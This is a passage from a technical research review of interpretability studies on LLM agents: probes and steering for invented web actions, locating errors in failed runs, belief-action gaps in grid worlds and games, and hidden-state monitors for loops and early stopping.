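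Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these errors, without splitting any episode between the training and test data. At the end of the prompt, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 at layer 18. Probes did better once the model had begun to write the action, and by then even the earliest layers carried a strong signal. The signal in those layers probably comes from simple features of the text, such as whether the model has just written "CLICK" or "TYPE".

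The prediction made before the first token is more interesting, but the study had no baseline that used only the text. Some pages may lead to this error more often than others. After the first step, the prompt also listed up to three earlier actions with a verdict on each. If an agent that has invented one element tends to invent another, a probe could score well by detecting the earlier failures.

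A program can catch this error without a probe by checking whether the action is on the list. The error is still useful for research because its labels are exact, which makes it a good test of whether interpretability methods can explain an agent's mistake.

### Changing the agent's choice

The researchers next steered the model with the probe's direction:

v = −(w/σ)/‖w/σ‖

Here w is the probe's list of weights and σ holds the standard deviation of each hidden-state entry, which converts the weights back to the state's original scale. The minus sign makes v point towards valid actions. They also tried tripling the output of chosen attention heads and halving the output of chosen MLPs, a method that had reduced errors in earlier work on answering from documents. The table gives the best steering results and some of the component edits.

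| Change | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at layer 17, as the model begins to identify the element | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Same steering, with the actions in a numbered list | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Steering at layer 18, end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| All heads in layer 22 tripled, MLPs in layers 22–24 halved | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Same, with all heads in layer 27 also tripled | 5.9% | 27.6% |
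| Ten most influential heads tripled, MLPs in layers 13, 15 and 24 halved | 4.4% | 3.5% |

At the rates in the top row, steering every action would reduce the share of invented actions from about 33% to just under 10%. That row uses a steering strength (α) of 40. Doubling the strength fixed no invented actions and broke 97% of the valid ones.

This is good evidence that the direction affects which action the model chooses, but weaker evidence that steering makes the model a better agent, because an action counted as fixed if it was on the list, whether or not it helped with the task. The percentages also imply that the main test included only about 41 invented actions. The researchers seem to have picked the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength on those same cases, so 85% is probably somewhat too high.

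For the second row, Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions in the prompt from JSON, a common format for structured data, to a numbered list, and asked the model to reply in the same style. The probes were then much worse at detecting errors. The steering direction learned from the JSON prompts still fixed 58.1% of invented actions, but this was fewer than with the original format. It also fixed fewer at the two lower strengths they tried, so the drop is unlikely to be chance, and the direction must partly depend on the format. Developers often change such details of an agent, so they would have to recheck a probe or steering direction each time.

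Aghzal and colleagues conclude from the component edits that no small group of heads and MLPs causes the error. The edits are weak evidence for this, because tripling or halving a component's output is a crude change that may disrupt other computations. For example, when the researchers multiplied a single MLP's output by ten, the model produced strings such as "VA R-1000000000", which look nothing like its natural mistakes.

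### Why the cause is hard to trace

Methods for tracing causes inside a model work best with pairs of short prompts that differ in one respect. If a researcher changes "Eiffel Tower" to "Colosseum" in a question about which city a landmark is in, the answer changes from Paris to Rome, so the two runs make a good pair for activation patching.

Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs for their agent. They took steps where the agent had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the list and ran the model again. It invented an action in only 38% of cases and otherwise chose something else from the list. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both versions of the run in only 28% of pairs, and the pages it had reached differed considerably in wording, so hidden states from later steps were no longer comparable. The 38% of cases with an invented action could still serve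 as matched pairs for a single step. That would be a useful experiment, although it could not explain errors that build up over several steps.

Even when runs don't diverge, the meaning of a direction can change as the context grows, as it did in the conversations replayed to Gemma. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* also gives a simpler example. The researchers found a direction that separated true from false answers to science questions, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. Along that direction, false answers to other questions then scored as more factual than true ones. Training the probe on opposite-day prompts as well did not prevent the reversals in the replayed conversations, and steering along a direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A threshold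 set at an agent's first step may therefore be wrong later in the run.

A choice can also depend on different parts of the prompt. When the web agent wrote "Search", Aghzal and colleagues added random noise to one part of the prompt at a time. The probability of "Search" fell to 0.33 when the noise was in the action list, but stayed near 0.67 when it was in the task description. The list clearly mattered, but this doesn't show which feature of it led the model to invent an element. Restoring the original hidden state at the last layer brought the probability back, but this is little further evidence because that state may already contain the finished prediction.

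Disturbing the list had less effect on many valid actions. In about half of them, the agent had used the same element before and could copy it from its action history. The same choice can therefore depend on different tokens at different steps, so an average over many steps may not describe any single step well.

Aghzal and colleagues also searched for interpretable features with a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text. The features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. The researchers suggest training autoencoders on agent transcripts, which might reveal features for goals or plans that seldom occur in other text.

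### Locating the error in a failed run

Language models are poor at finding where an error began when it surfaces many steps later. In *AgentHallu*, the best of 13 models found the responsible step 41.1% of the time. For errors in tool use, the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%, not far above the 7.2% expected from guessing. The models date from 2025, and Liu and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by removing the runs on which four model judges all agreed.

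In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors can be located more accurately from a model's hidden states than from its answers. They gave failed transcripts from the Who&When dataset to seven small models and trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each step. With Qwen2.5 7B, the probe identified the step labelled as the error in 47.6% of the shorter transcripts, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. On the longer transcripts, which averaged 29 steps, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%.

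Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, but unlike the prompts, the probe had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that errors in Who&When typically begin about 18% of the way through a run, so a probe could gain a lot by favouring early steps. Comparing the probe with a rule based only on position would test this. Such a rule matched the probes that Subhnil and colleagues trained to find faulty reasoning steps. The labels are also uncertain, since the origin that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* identified was the same as the labelled step in only 40 of 88 runs.

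In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues picked out attention heads that tended to attend to the faulty step, combined their votes to select a step, and then adjusted other heads so that the model would name it. For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised accuracy on the shorter transcripts to 30.2%. The method needed labelled examples to choose the heads but didn't involve training a classifier on the hidden states, so the result is somewhat better evidence that the model itself computes something about where the error is.

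Asking a stronger model to find the labelled step worked about as well as probing a small one. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52.4% of the shorter transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the longer ones. Unlike a review of the finished run, the probe scored each step using only the transcript up to that point, so it could work while the agent was still acting. But the probed models were reading other agents' transcripts, and an agent's hidden states may carry less information about a mistake it is making itself.

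## Do agents hold correct beliefs about their environment that they fail to act on?

Agents probably do sometimes hold correct beliefs that they fail to act on, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Agents often ignore useful information that their tools have just shown them, and in simple games they would usually earn more by acting on what a probe can decode from their hidden states. Establishing that the agent itself held the belief is harder. In one set of experiments the belief was wrong, and in another the model had probably never computed it.

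When an agent carries on after an empty file listing, it may never have represented that the folder had moved, which is a failure of state estimation, or it may have represented this and carried on anyway, which is a failure of control. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) separates these failures in a simulated business where an agent manages inventory for 26 weeks while hidden conditions, such as demand or supplier reliability, change. The paper compares the agent with a reference policy that sees only the same weekly symptoms. A reference policy that knew in advance about a failing supplier would outperform even an agent that reasoned perfectly, so its better performance would not show that the agent had ignored anything it knew.

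### Solutions that agents see and ignore

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete task solutions in the agents' environments. On Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench (software repairs), the solution was a file in the working directory. On AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, notes and calendars, the researchers added a command documented as returning the full solution. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025.

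| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution | Tasks completed without a solution available | Tasks completed with one available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.54% | 0.53% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

On the first two benchmarks, an agent that "saw" the file may have seen only its name in a listing. But a more explicit name didn't make agents use the file more often. In one SWE-Bench test, they opened or ran "SOLUTION.sh" in 8.4% of runs and "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md" in 7.0%.

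Agents used the solutions less when they had more tools. Engländer and colleagues found that adding a file editor to the basic command line reduced gpt-oss-120b's use of the solutions from 16.0% to 8.4% in one of the two agent programs they tested, and from 17.4% to 11.3% in the other. They suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing without first examining its surroundings.

More reasoning had the opposite effect on Terminal-Bench, where use rose from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. Use also rose from 18% to 46% among runs in which the agent saw a solution, so the increase was not just because it found more solutions. On AppWorld, use stayed near zero at every setting.

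Training also affected how often agents used the solution. Engländer and colleagues trained copies of one model on either AppWorld tasks or a broader set of terminal tasks. The copy trained on AppWorld completed more AppWorld tasks on the first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but over ten attempts it used the solution at least once on 26.9% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for the other copy. Three ways of training agents to use unexpected information, one of which removed and restored files partway through a task, did not make them use it more often.

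The agents may have suspected a trap or considered the solution off limits. To test this, the researchers had another language model read the agents' reasoning in the three turns after each sighting. In the AppWorld runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution but did not use it, the reasoning never mentioned the solution in 78% of cases, mentioned it without following up in 21%, and expressed suspicion in none. On Terminal-Bench, the reasoning mentioned the solution in about half of the cases, so agents don't always overlook it. Written reasoning can also leave out things that influence a model, including a trained reluctance to use ready-made answers.

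The agents could use the solutions when prompted. On Terminal-Bench, asking an agent when it found a solution whether anything it had observed might be relevant raised use from 37% to 53%. Telling the agent to find and run the file raised use to 95%.

Engländer and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their study cannot tell failures of state estimation from failures of control.

### Dividing an agent's regret

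*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal representations of an agent to separate its beliefs from its actions. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves through a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, where it has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, but none of its earlier moves. It reasons in writing and then moves left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 3,194 of these decisions.

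To estimate the agent's beliefs, the researchers trained probes to predict its position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Together, the probes give a probability q(s) for every possible state s. The researchers estimated these beliefs at the end of the prompt and again at the end of the reasoning. They also made the model choose a move without reasoning.

To estimate what the agent wants, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from choices. It gives each state a value g(s), adjusted so that the agent's actual moves become as probable as possible under the rule

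p(a | s) = exp(g(T(s, a))) / Σ exp(g(T(s, a′))), over all four moves a′

where T(s, a) is the state that move a leads to. A move is more probable if it leads somewhere more valuable.

Okcu and colleagues then asked how much value the agent's move loses. The expected regret Δ compares the move with the best one for each possible state, and averages the loss over q. It splits exactly into two parts, Δ = R + I:

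R = max E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

I = E[max g(T(s, a′))] − max E[g(T(s, a′))]

Here a is the agent's move, E is the average over the states in q, and each maximum is over the four moves a′. R is the belief–action gap, or how much the agent loses by not choosing the best single move given the decoded belief. I is the value of perfect state information, or how much more the agent would gain by knowing the exact state before choosing.

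In the paper's worked example, the probes spread probability over nine possible positions for the agent. The agent goes right, which has an average value of 2.47, but the best single move would be up, at 3.95. If the agent knew its position, it could choose the best move for that position and average 5.34. R is therefore 1.48 (3.95 − 2.47), I is 1.39 (5.34 − 3.95), and Δ is their sum, 2.87. Only R counts against the agent's use of its beliefs, so the measure meets the standard of fairness in *STOCKTAKE*.

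The table gives the averages for all decisions, and for states that the probes had not seen in training.

| Quantity | All, before reasoning | All, after reasoning | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ (expected regret) | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| R (belief–action gap) | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| I (value of perfect information) | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

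Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs but does not make those beliefs more precise. There are reasons to doubt both claims.

The first half depends on the estimated values, which fit the agent poorly. They predicted 29.2% of its moves without reasoning and 45.2% after reasoning, while guessing at random among four moves would predict 25%. Much of R may therefore come from errors in the values, and R may fall after reasoning partly because the values fit better. The researchers also estimated the two sets of values separately, so a loss of 0.1 may not mean the same thing before and after reasoning.

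The prompt shows the agent the whole grid, so it has perfect information. In unseen states, the probes named the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. *I* seems to measure the probes' failures more than gaps in the agent's knowledge. In a comparison on 15 states, the model correctly answered every question about which neighbouring cells were blocked, while the probes made mistakes for most directions.

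### Correct answers followed by bad moves

The model's direct answers give simpler evidence of a gap between belief and action. In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, the researchers separately asked the model whether the way was blocked, and it correctly said that it was. Three cases are very few, and the question may have prompted the model to work out something it had not considered when it moved.

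Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, usually about halfway through the reasoning. In a smaller set of decisions, they also asked the model six questions at each point: whether there was a wall in each direction, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Of the 682 changes of move, only 14 coincided with an answer becoming right or wrong. In 66 of the 161 switches from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

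So the agent's choice can get worse while its answers about its surroundings stay correct. But an agent can know where the nearest walls are without knowing which route to the goal is shortest. Some of these switches may be planning errors, in which the agent has the facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them.

The hidden states also gave no clear sign that the agent had noticed a mistake. Certain patterns of activity were more common when the agent's preferred move changed, but they seem to accompany any such change, since the same patterns appeared whether the new move was better or worse.

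To find out what controls the model's choice of move, the researchers edited its reasoning text or its hidden states. When they added one sentence calling the model's second choice correct, its preference switched in every case where the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. Steering the hidden states along a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than steering in a random direction. Replacing the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

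The contrast is weaker evidence than it appears. The median reasoning text was 1,480 tokens long, so replacing the last 12 states left almost all of the original reasoning available to the model's attention.

The grid world also doesn't test how agents handle a sudden change. The agent sees the current grid at each step and has no record of earlier steps, so a moved wall could not contradict anything it remembered. Testing this would require an environment with a history and hidden changes, like the one in *STOCKTAKE*.

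### How much an agent could earn from a decoded belief

A loss in points is easier to interpret than a gap between a probe's score and a model's answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written answers flagged 45.1% of the dangerous ones. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. But AUROC measures how well the probe ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones, while 45.1% is a detection rate, so subtracting one from the other is not meaningful. A model that ranked the cases perfectly could still flag fewer than half of the dangerous ones if its threshold for flagging was high.

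Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, avoid this problem by measuring payoffs. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on three games. In the simplest, two players each choose A or B in every round, and the prompt gives the payoffs and the history. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. The researchers trained a linear probe to decode this probability from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, then computed the best response to it:

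best response = the action a with the highest Σ b(a′) u(a, a′), over the opponent's actions a′

where b(a′) is the decoded probability that the opponent plays a′ and u(a, a′) is the payoff. Suppose A pays 2 points against A and 8 against B, while B pays 6 against A and 4 against B. If the probe gives the opponent a 70% chance of playing B, A is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 points and B is worth 4.6, so A is the best response.

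For all three models, the best response to the decoded belief earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure exaggerates the problem because the comparison averages the model's payoff over the probabilities it gives the two actions. A model that chose A, the better action in the example, with probability 0.9 would average 6.04 points, which counts as a loss. So the 95% mostly reflects how often the probe identifies the better action.

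The average payoffs are more informative. Llama's play closed only 34.4% of the payoff gap between random and optimal play, and acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the rest. The conclusion was the same when Sobotka and colleagues counted only the model's most probable action.

The models therefore play badly, but they may do so for reasons other than ignoring a belief about the opponent. The payoffs were drawn at random, so in about half of the games, including the one in the paper's example prompt, one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses the wrong action in these games has failed to compare the payoffs, and no belief about the opponent would have helped it.

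The models also favoured the letter A. When A was the best response, they often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they gave B much less when B was best. They still favoured A when the researchers swapped the labels. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs, so part of the difficulty seems to lie in turning beliefs into actions.

### Does the probe read a belief that the model uses?

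A probe might read a representation that doesn't affect the model's choice, and the steering results don't rule this out. Steering the hidden states towards a different belief about the opponent moved the choice in the expected direction in about 70% of trials of the simple game, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss-20b in a poker game, the figure was about 50%.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that their payoff result holds whether or not the model uses the information that the probe decodes. The comparison doesn't alter the hidden states, and it shows that the information available when the model chooses is enough for better play. They add that every component that reads the residual stream begins with a linear operation, so whatever a linear probe can decode is also available to the rest of the network. If the choice depends on a less accurate representation, they still count this as a belief–action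 gap, because the model has failed to route good information to its decision. They also found the same gap when they asked the models to state their beliefs, which requires no probe.

The reply supports the claim that useful information goes unused, but it does not show that the model believes one thing and does another. By the criteria of Harding and of Herrmann and Levinstein, information that a system never uses is not a belief. "Within reach" also overstates how accessible the information is to the model, since the probe learned to find it from thousands of labelled games and the model had no such training.

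The prompt itself may supply most of the information in this case. Sobotka and colleagues trained another linear predictor directly on the history and payoffs in the prompt. It did much worse than the probe at predicting the equilibrium strategies, which require a calculation. But it did almost as well at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is close to the share of past rounds in which the opponent played A. The payoff comparison uses only the opponent's strategy, so counting the opponent's moves would probably produce nearly the same gain without access to hidden states.

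In another version of the game, good choices did not seem to depend on the decoded belief. The opponent was one of two types, and Llama could tell them apart only by working out an equilibrium from their payoffs. Probes were least accurate at decoding the type in this version, yet Llama chose the best response in 94% of games, more often than in the easier versions. Llama may have computed its action directly from the history and payoffs.

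In GPT-5.4 mini, a stronger model whose hidden states are not public, the gap between stated beliefs and play largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

If one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, seeing an A should raise the log-odds of the second type by log(0.63/0.28) = 0.81 in every round. Llama's decoded beliefs moved by about the right amount early in the game but too little later. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value. The opponent's type never changed in these games, but an agent that responds less and less to new evidence would probably also be slow to detect such a change.

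### Beliefs that survive a contrary observation

In ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, an agent may see a knife on a countertop and then write that it still needs to find a knife. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) collected 100 cases of trained agents neglecting such an observation and estimated the agents' beliefs before and after it.

They read these beliefs from the model's outputs, not from its hidden states. They added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether the key is in the box, and compared the scores the model gave to the two answers:

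A = y[(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no, with the history) − (ℓ_yes − ℓ_no, without it)]

where ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the scores for "yes" and "no", and y is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The second term removes any general tendency to answer "yes" to that question. A is positive when the model leans towards the truth.

A was close to zero before the agent acted. It became strongly negative after the agent had written its action but before it saw the result. When the result arrived, A rose slightly but remained negative. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia, meaning that the agent forms an expectation when it acts and keeps that expectation even after an observation contradicts it.

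The agent acts on its belief, but the belief is wrong, so this is not a gap between belief and action. The final negative value is also partly a result of how the researchers selected cases. They chose cases in which the agent's next thought ignored the observation, and the answers matched that thought more than 90% of the time. It is more informative that the wrong belief appears after the action and before its result.

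When Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last two turns, which still included the observation, 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia, so an overcrowded context doesn't explain the failure. In another test, they added a correct description of the environment to the history. The agents then answered correctly and completed more of the tasks, which suggests that the wrong belief had held them back. However, the description also restated the neglected fact more clearly, so the added emphasis alone might explain the improvement.

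The trained agents in this study were small (1.7 or 3 billion parameters). Their hidden states might have contained the right information even when their answers were wrong. For example, Llama's internal representation of surprise affects its predictions but does not seem to drive its reports.

### A count that the model may never have kept

An agent can also lack a belief that it needs. For example, a login page may lock an account after three failed attempts but show the same error each time. An agent can then tell that the account is locked only by counting the attempts. An August 2026 experiment tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B tracks the state of such a page. The model read about 4,000 invented agent sessions but did not act in them. Under the rules, logging out reset the count of failures, and a lockout was permanent. A session could be in one of six states: logged in, logged out with zero,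 one or two failures, locked, or in breach of the rules.

A linear probe on the model's hidden states identified the correct state 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that saw only the text and 20% for always guessing the most common state. In some sessions the order of events mattered, since logging in and then out leaves a different state from logging out and then in. The probe was right 80.8% of the time in these sessions, while no method that ignored order could exceed 60.4%, so the model tracked the sequence of events at least in part.

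The agent did not seem to count to three failures. In sessions where order mattered, the probe distinguished two failures from a lockout with only 50.8% accuracy, about chance, and no layer did meaningfully better. Stating the rule at the start of the session raised accuracy only to 56%.

The probe's errors also changed over time. Immediately after a second failed attempt, it classified the state correctly 82% of the time. This fell to 34% after two to four uneventful turns and to 10% after five to eight, usually because the probe classified the account as locked. For accounts that were actually locked, accuracy rose from 59% to as much as 96% over a similar number of turns.

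The probe may indicate a lockout that never happened even if the model doesn't believe in one, because a probe always gives an answer. This one's confidence was 79% to 93% even when it was wrong. As a split-half check, the researchers trained two new probes on separate halves of the training data and compared their answers where the original probe had been wrong. If the model had stored a definite but incorrect count, the two probes should have given the same answer. Their answers matched in only 34% of these cases, which suggests that the model had stored no definite count and that the probes' answers were arbitrary.

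The drift towards "locked" may come from the probe rather than the model. A locked account stays locked, so long uneventful stretches may have been more common in locked sessions, and the probe could have learned to predict "locked" after such a stretch.

The check is limited because each new probe had only half the data, and because the cases the original probe got wrong are likely to be hard for any probe. Comparing the 34% with the agreement rate on cases the original probe got right would show how much of the disagreement is due to a missing count. The model is also very small by current standards, and larger models may well be able to count to three.

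Studies of belief–action gaps treat whatever a probe decodes as the agent's belief, so they could use the same check of comparing two half-trained probes. The grid-world probes usually put the agent in the wrong cell in states they had not seen in training. If two half-trained probes chose the same wrong cell, the model had probably lost track of its position. If they disagreed, the probes had more likely failed to find a position that the model could still read from its prompt.

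## Could internal signals be surfaced so that agents notice changed conditions?

Surfacing internal signals might help agents notice changed conditions, but most of the evidence comes from tasks whose conditions stay the same. In those tasks, probes have helped small agents get out of loops and have cut short many runs that would have failed. They are much worse at showing which of several attempts at the same task is going wrong, and interrupting an agent can make it fail when it would otherwise have succeeded.

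An internal signal could reach an agent in three ways. A probe could detect the signal and trigger a warning, a new plan or a stop. A tool could translate hidden states into text for a monitor or the agent to read. Or developers could train the model to report the signal or act on it unaided. Steering instead changes the signal directly. This mostly failed to correct reasoning, but it fixed many of a web agent's invented actions.

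### Warnings and extra reasoning

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, built a monitor to detect when an agent repeats itself, drifts off the task or gets stuck. Their main agent, Gemma 4 E4B, worked through each task in six steps. Every two steps, a linear probe read the average hidden state of the last ten tokens and estimated whether the reasoning had degraded. If the probe indicated that it had, the system added guidance to the agent's context. Another version used a separate call to ask the model whether the agent was on track.

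The separate call reduced repetition by 52% to 62% on tasks prone to loops and increased computation by about 11%. The probe added no measurable computation, because the agent had already produced the hidden states. Its highest AUROC was 0.840, but that was the best of four layers, measured on 35 examples with approximate labels. The monitors helped most on open-ended and loop-prone tasks, and had no effect or did harm on more structured ones, such as database decisions.

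Khan and Khan fairly describe this as a feasibility study. They compared the probe with the separate call and with no monitor, but not with guidance at random times, which might also break a loop. Repetition is also visible in the text, and the coding agent OpenHands already looks for five kinds of stalling with fixed rules. A probe would be more useful for problems that leave no trace in the text.

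Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, used the movement of hidden states between turns to decide when an agent should reason for longer. They recorded the hidden state h_t at the end of each user message, before the agent acted, and computed

κ_t = (v_t · v_{t−1}) / (‖v_t‖ ‖v_{t−1}‖), where v_t = h_t − h_{t−1}

κ is the cosine of the angle between two successive movements of the state. If a toy state moves from (0, 0) to (2, 1) and then back to (1, 0), the movements are (2, 1) and (−1, −1), and κ is about −0.95. A second measure tracks whether the states spread out or contract as the conversation continues. In failed episodes, κ was more negative on average and the states spread out less.

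The policy based on these measures raised success on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, from 24.1% to 39.6% and used 11.2% fewer tokens. This is the most encouraging result for feeding an internal signal back to an agent. It is less certain how much of the gain depends on the geometry, since extra reasoning might help at many turns. The fair comparison is with a policy that adds the same amount of reasoning at randomly chosen turns.

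The measures are also hard to interpret. The paper treats a negative κ as a reversal of direction, but states scattered at random around a fixed point would give a κ of about −0.5 with no underlying change of direction. The average gap in κ between correct and failed episodes was only 0.03 to 0.15. Failed episodes also lasted longer. The researchers numbered the states by turn to account for this, but an average over a longer episode still includes later turns, which may differ for other reasons.

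### Stopping a run early

A probe can also be used to end a run that seems likely to fail. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They trained a separate probe for each of the first six rounds, using the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action. On TextCraft, two of the models' probes reached AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after one round. On WebShop, the probe AUROC for the smallest model rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third.

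A successful run has to pass every check, so adding checks can stop more successful runs. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs continue, between 96% and 98% pass both, depending on whether the checks stop the same runs. Ruan and colleagues therefore set the six thresholds together, so that a chosen share of successful runs would continue to the end. With a target of 90%, stopping early saved between 25% and 60% of generated tokens, depending on the model and task. With a target of 95%, it saved at most 45%.

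A 90% target means losing about one successful run in ten. Stricter guarantees need a lot of data. If a system's true survival rate were 99%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 299 successful runs survive in a row, so a developer needs at least that many successful runs to guarantee 99% survival with 95% confidence. The guarantee from Ruan and colleagues' method also holds only while new runs resemble those used to set the thresholds, which is a serious limitation for a system meant to notice change. They say that if conditions change, developers would need new labelled data for the probes and thresholds.

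The probe saved more than a monitor that used only simple features of the agent's behaviour, such as token probabilities and the number of earlier error messages. For the smallest model on WebShop, the probe saved 41.6% at the 95% target and the monitor saved 9.9%. A monitor that was better at reading the agent's text might narrow that gap.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such a reader in *StopLoss*. It uses language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that read an agent's last three actions and their results, so it works with agents whose hidden states are not public. On one set of software repairs by GPT-5.6 Luna, it kept 99.0% of the successful runs but stopped only 5.0% of the failing ones, which lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On a more expensive set, it lowered that cost by 24.2% but kept only 72.2% of the successful runs.

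Claude Opus 5 predicted failure in another agent's runs better than any other monitor in the study, with an AUROC of 0.747, but its calls were so expensive that using it raised the cost per solved task by 34.7%. A hidden-state probe would avoid most of that expense, but it requires access to the internals of the model being probed.

### Telling a bad run from a hard task

An early-stopping probe can score well by recognising hard tasks. That may be enough to save computation, but an agent needs a signal about its current run to notice that a folder has moved. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured how much of the usual score comes from task difficulty and how much comes from information about the particular run.

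The paper's first example uses two repair tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent solved the first task in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. As with the easy and hard questions in the first section, a predictor that uses only each task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.900 when attempts from both tasks are pooled, but 0.500 within either task.

The same thing happens in large collections of runs, for a reason that follows from how AUROC counts pairs:

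A_pooled = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross

Here w is the share of failed–successful pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model, A_within is the AUROC on those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC on the rest. In one collection of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, w was 0.00068. If a monitor went from guessing to perfect discrimination within tasks and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC there would rise by only 0.00034.

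On about 80,000 runs by three Llama models, a predictor using only each model's failure rate on each task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Monitors that read the early part of a run had a within-task AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. In the Llama runs, that figure rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty.

It was also weaker for stronger agents. Across 17 models in another collection, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These models also differ in ways other than ability, but the pattern suggests that results from small agents may overstate how well a monitor would work on current ones.

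Those scores come from monitors that read text. The researchers separately tested hidden-state probes on coding runs by two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. The probes read four layers after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one combination of layer and turn was reliably above chance, at 0.551 for Qwen. The Laguna data included enough repeated attempts to rule out an AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal.

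Probes could read other information from the hidden states, recovering the length of the run almost exactly and, in the best case, identifying the software project perfectly. In pooled comparisons of the Laguna runs, three simple measures of length predicted failure better than the best hidden-state probe.

These results seem to conflict with the 0.86 that Ruan and colleagues report after one round. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspect that task difficulty explains the earlier score. This is possible because Ruan's main scores pool different tasks, but the studies also differ in their agents and tasks. Small models playing crafting games may make clearer early mistakes than agents repairing software. Ruan and colleagues ran each task four or eight times, so comparing runs of the same task in their data could settle the question.

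Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how accurate a monitor must be by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. Their policy could use another model's record to choose which tasks to attempt, and could also use simulated monitors of varying accuracy to stop runs after five turns. Adding stops solved more tasks only once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor's mistakes fell mainly on harder tasks, it needed an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00.

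Those thresholds apply to stopping the agent, which throws away all its work. A warning is less disruptive and might be worth giving on weaker evidence. The thresholds also depend on the tasks and the budget. On another collection of tasks, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

More importantly, the 0.51 may not apply to changed conditions. Repeated attempts at a coding task normally start from the same files, so they differ mainly in what the agent chose to do. If someone moves a folder during one run, that run also includes an external event, and the hidden states might respond strongly to it. The low score shows that ordinary early failures are hard to predict, but it doesn't show whether a probe could detect such an event.

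### When an alarm makes the agent worse

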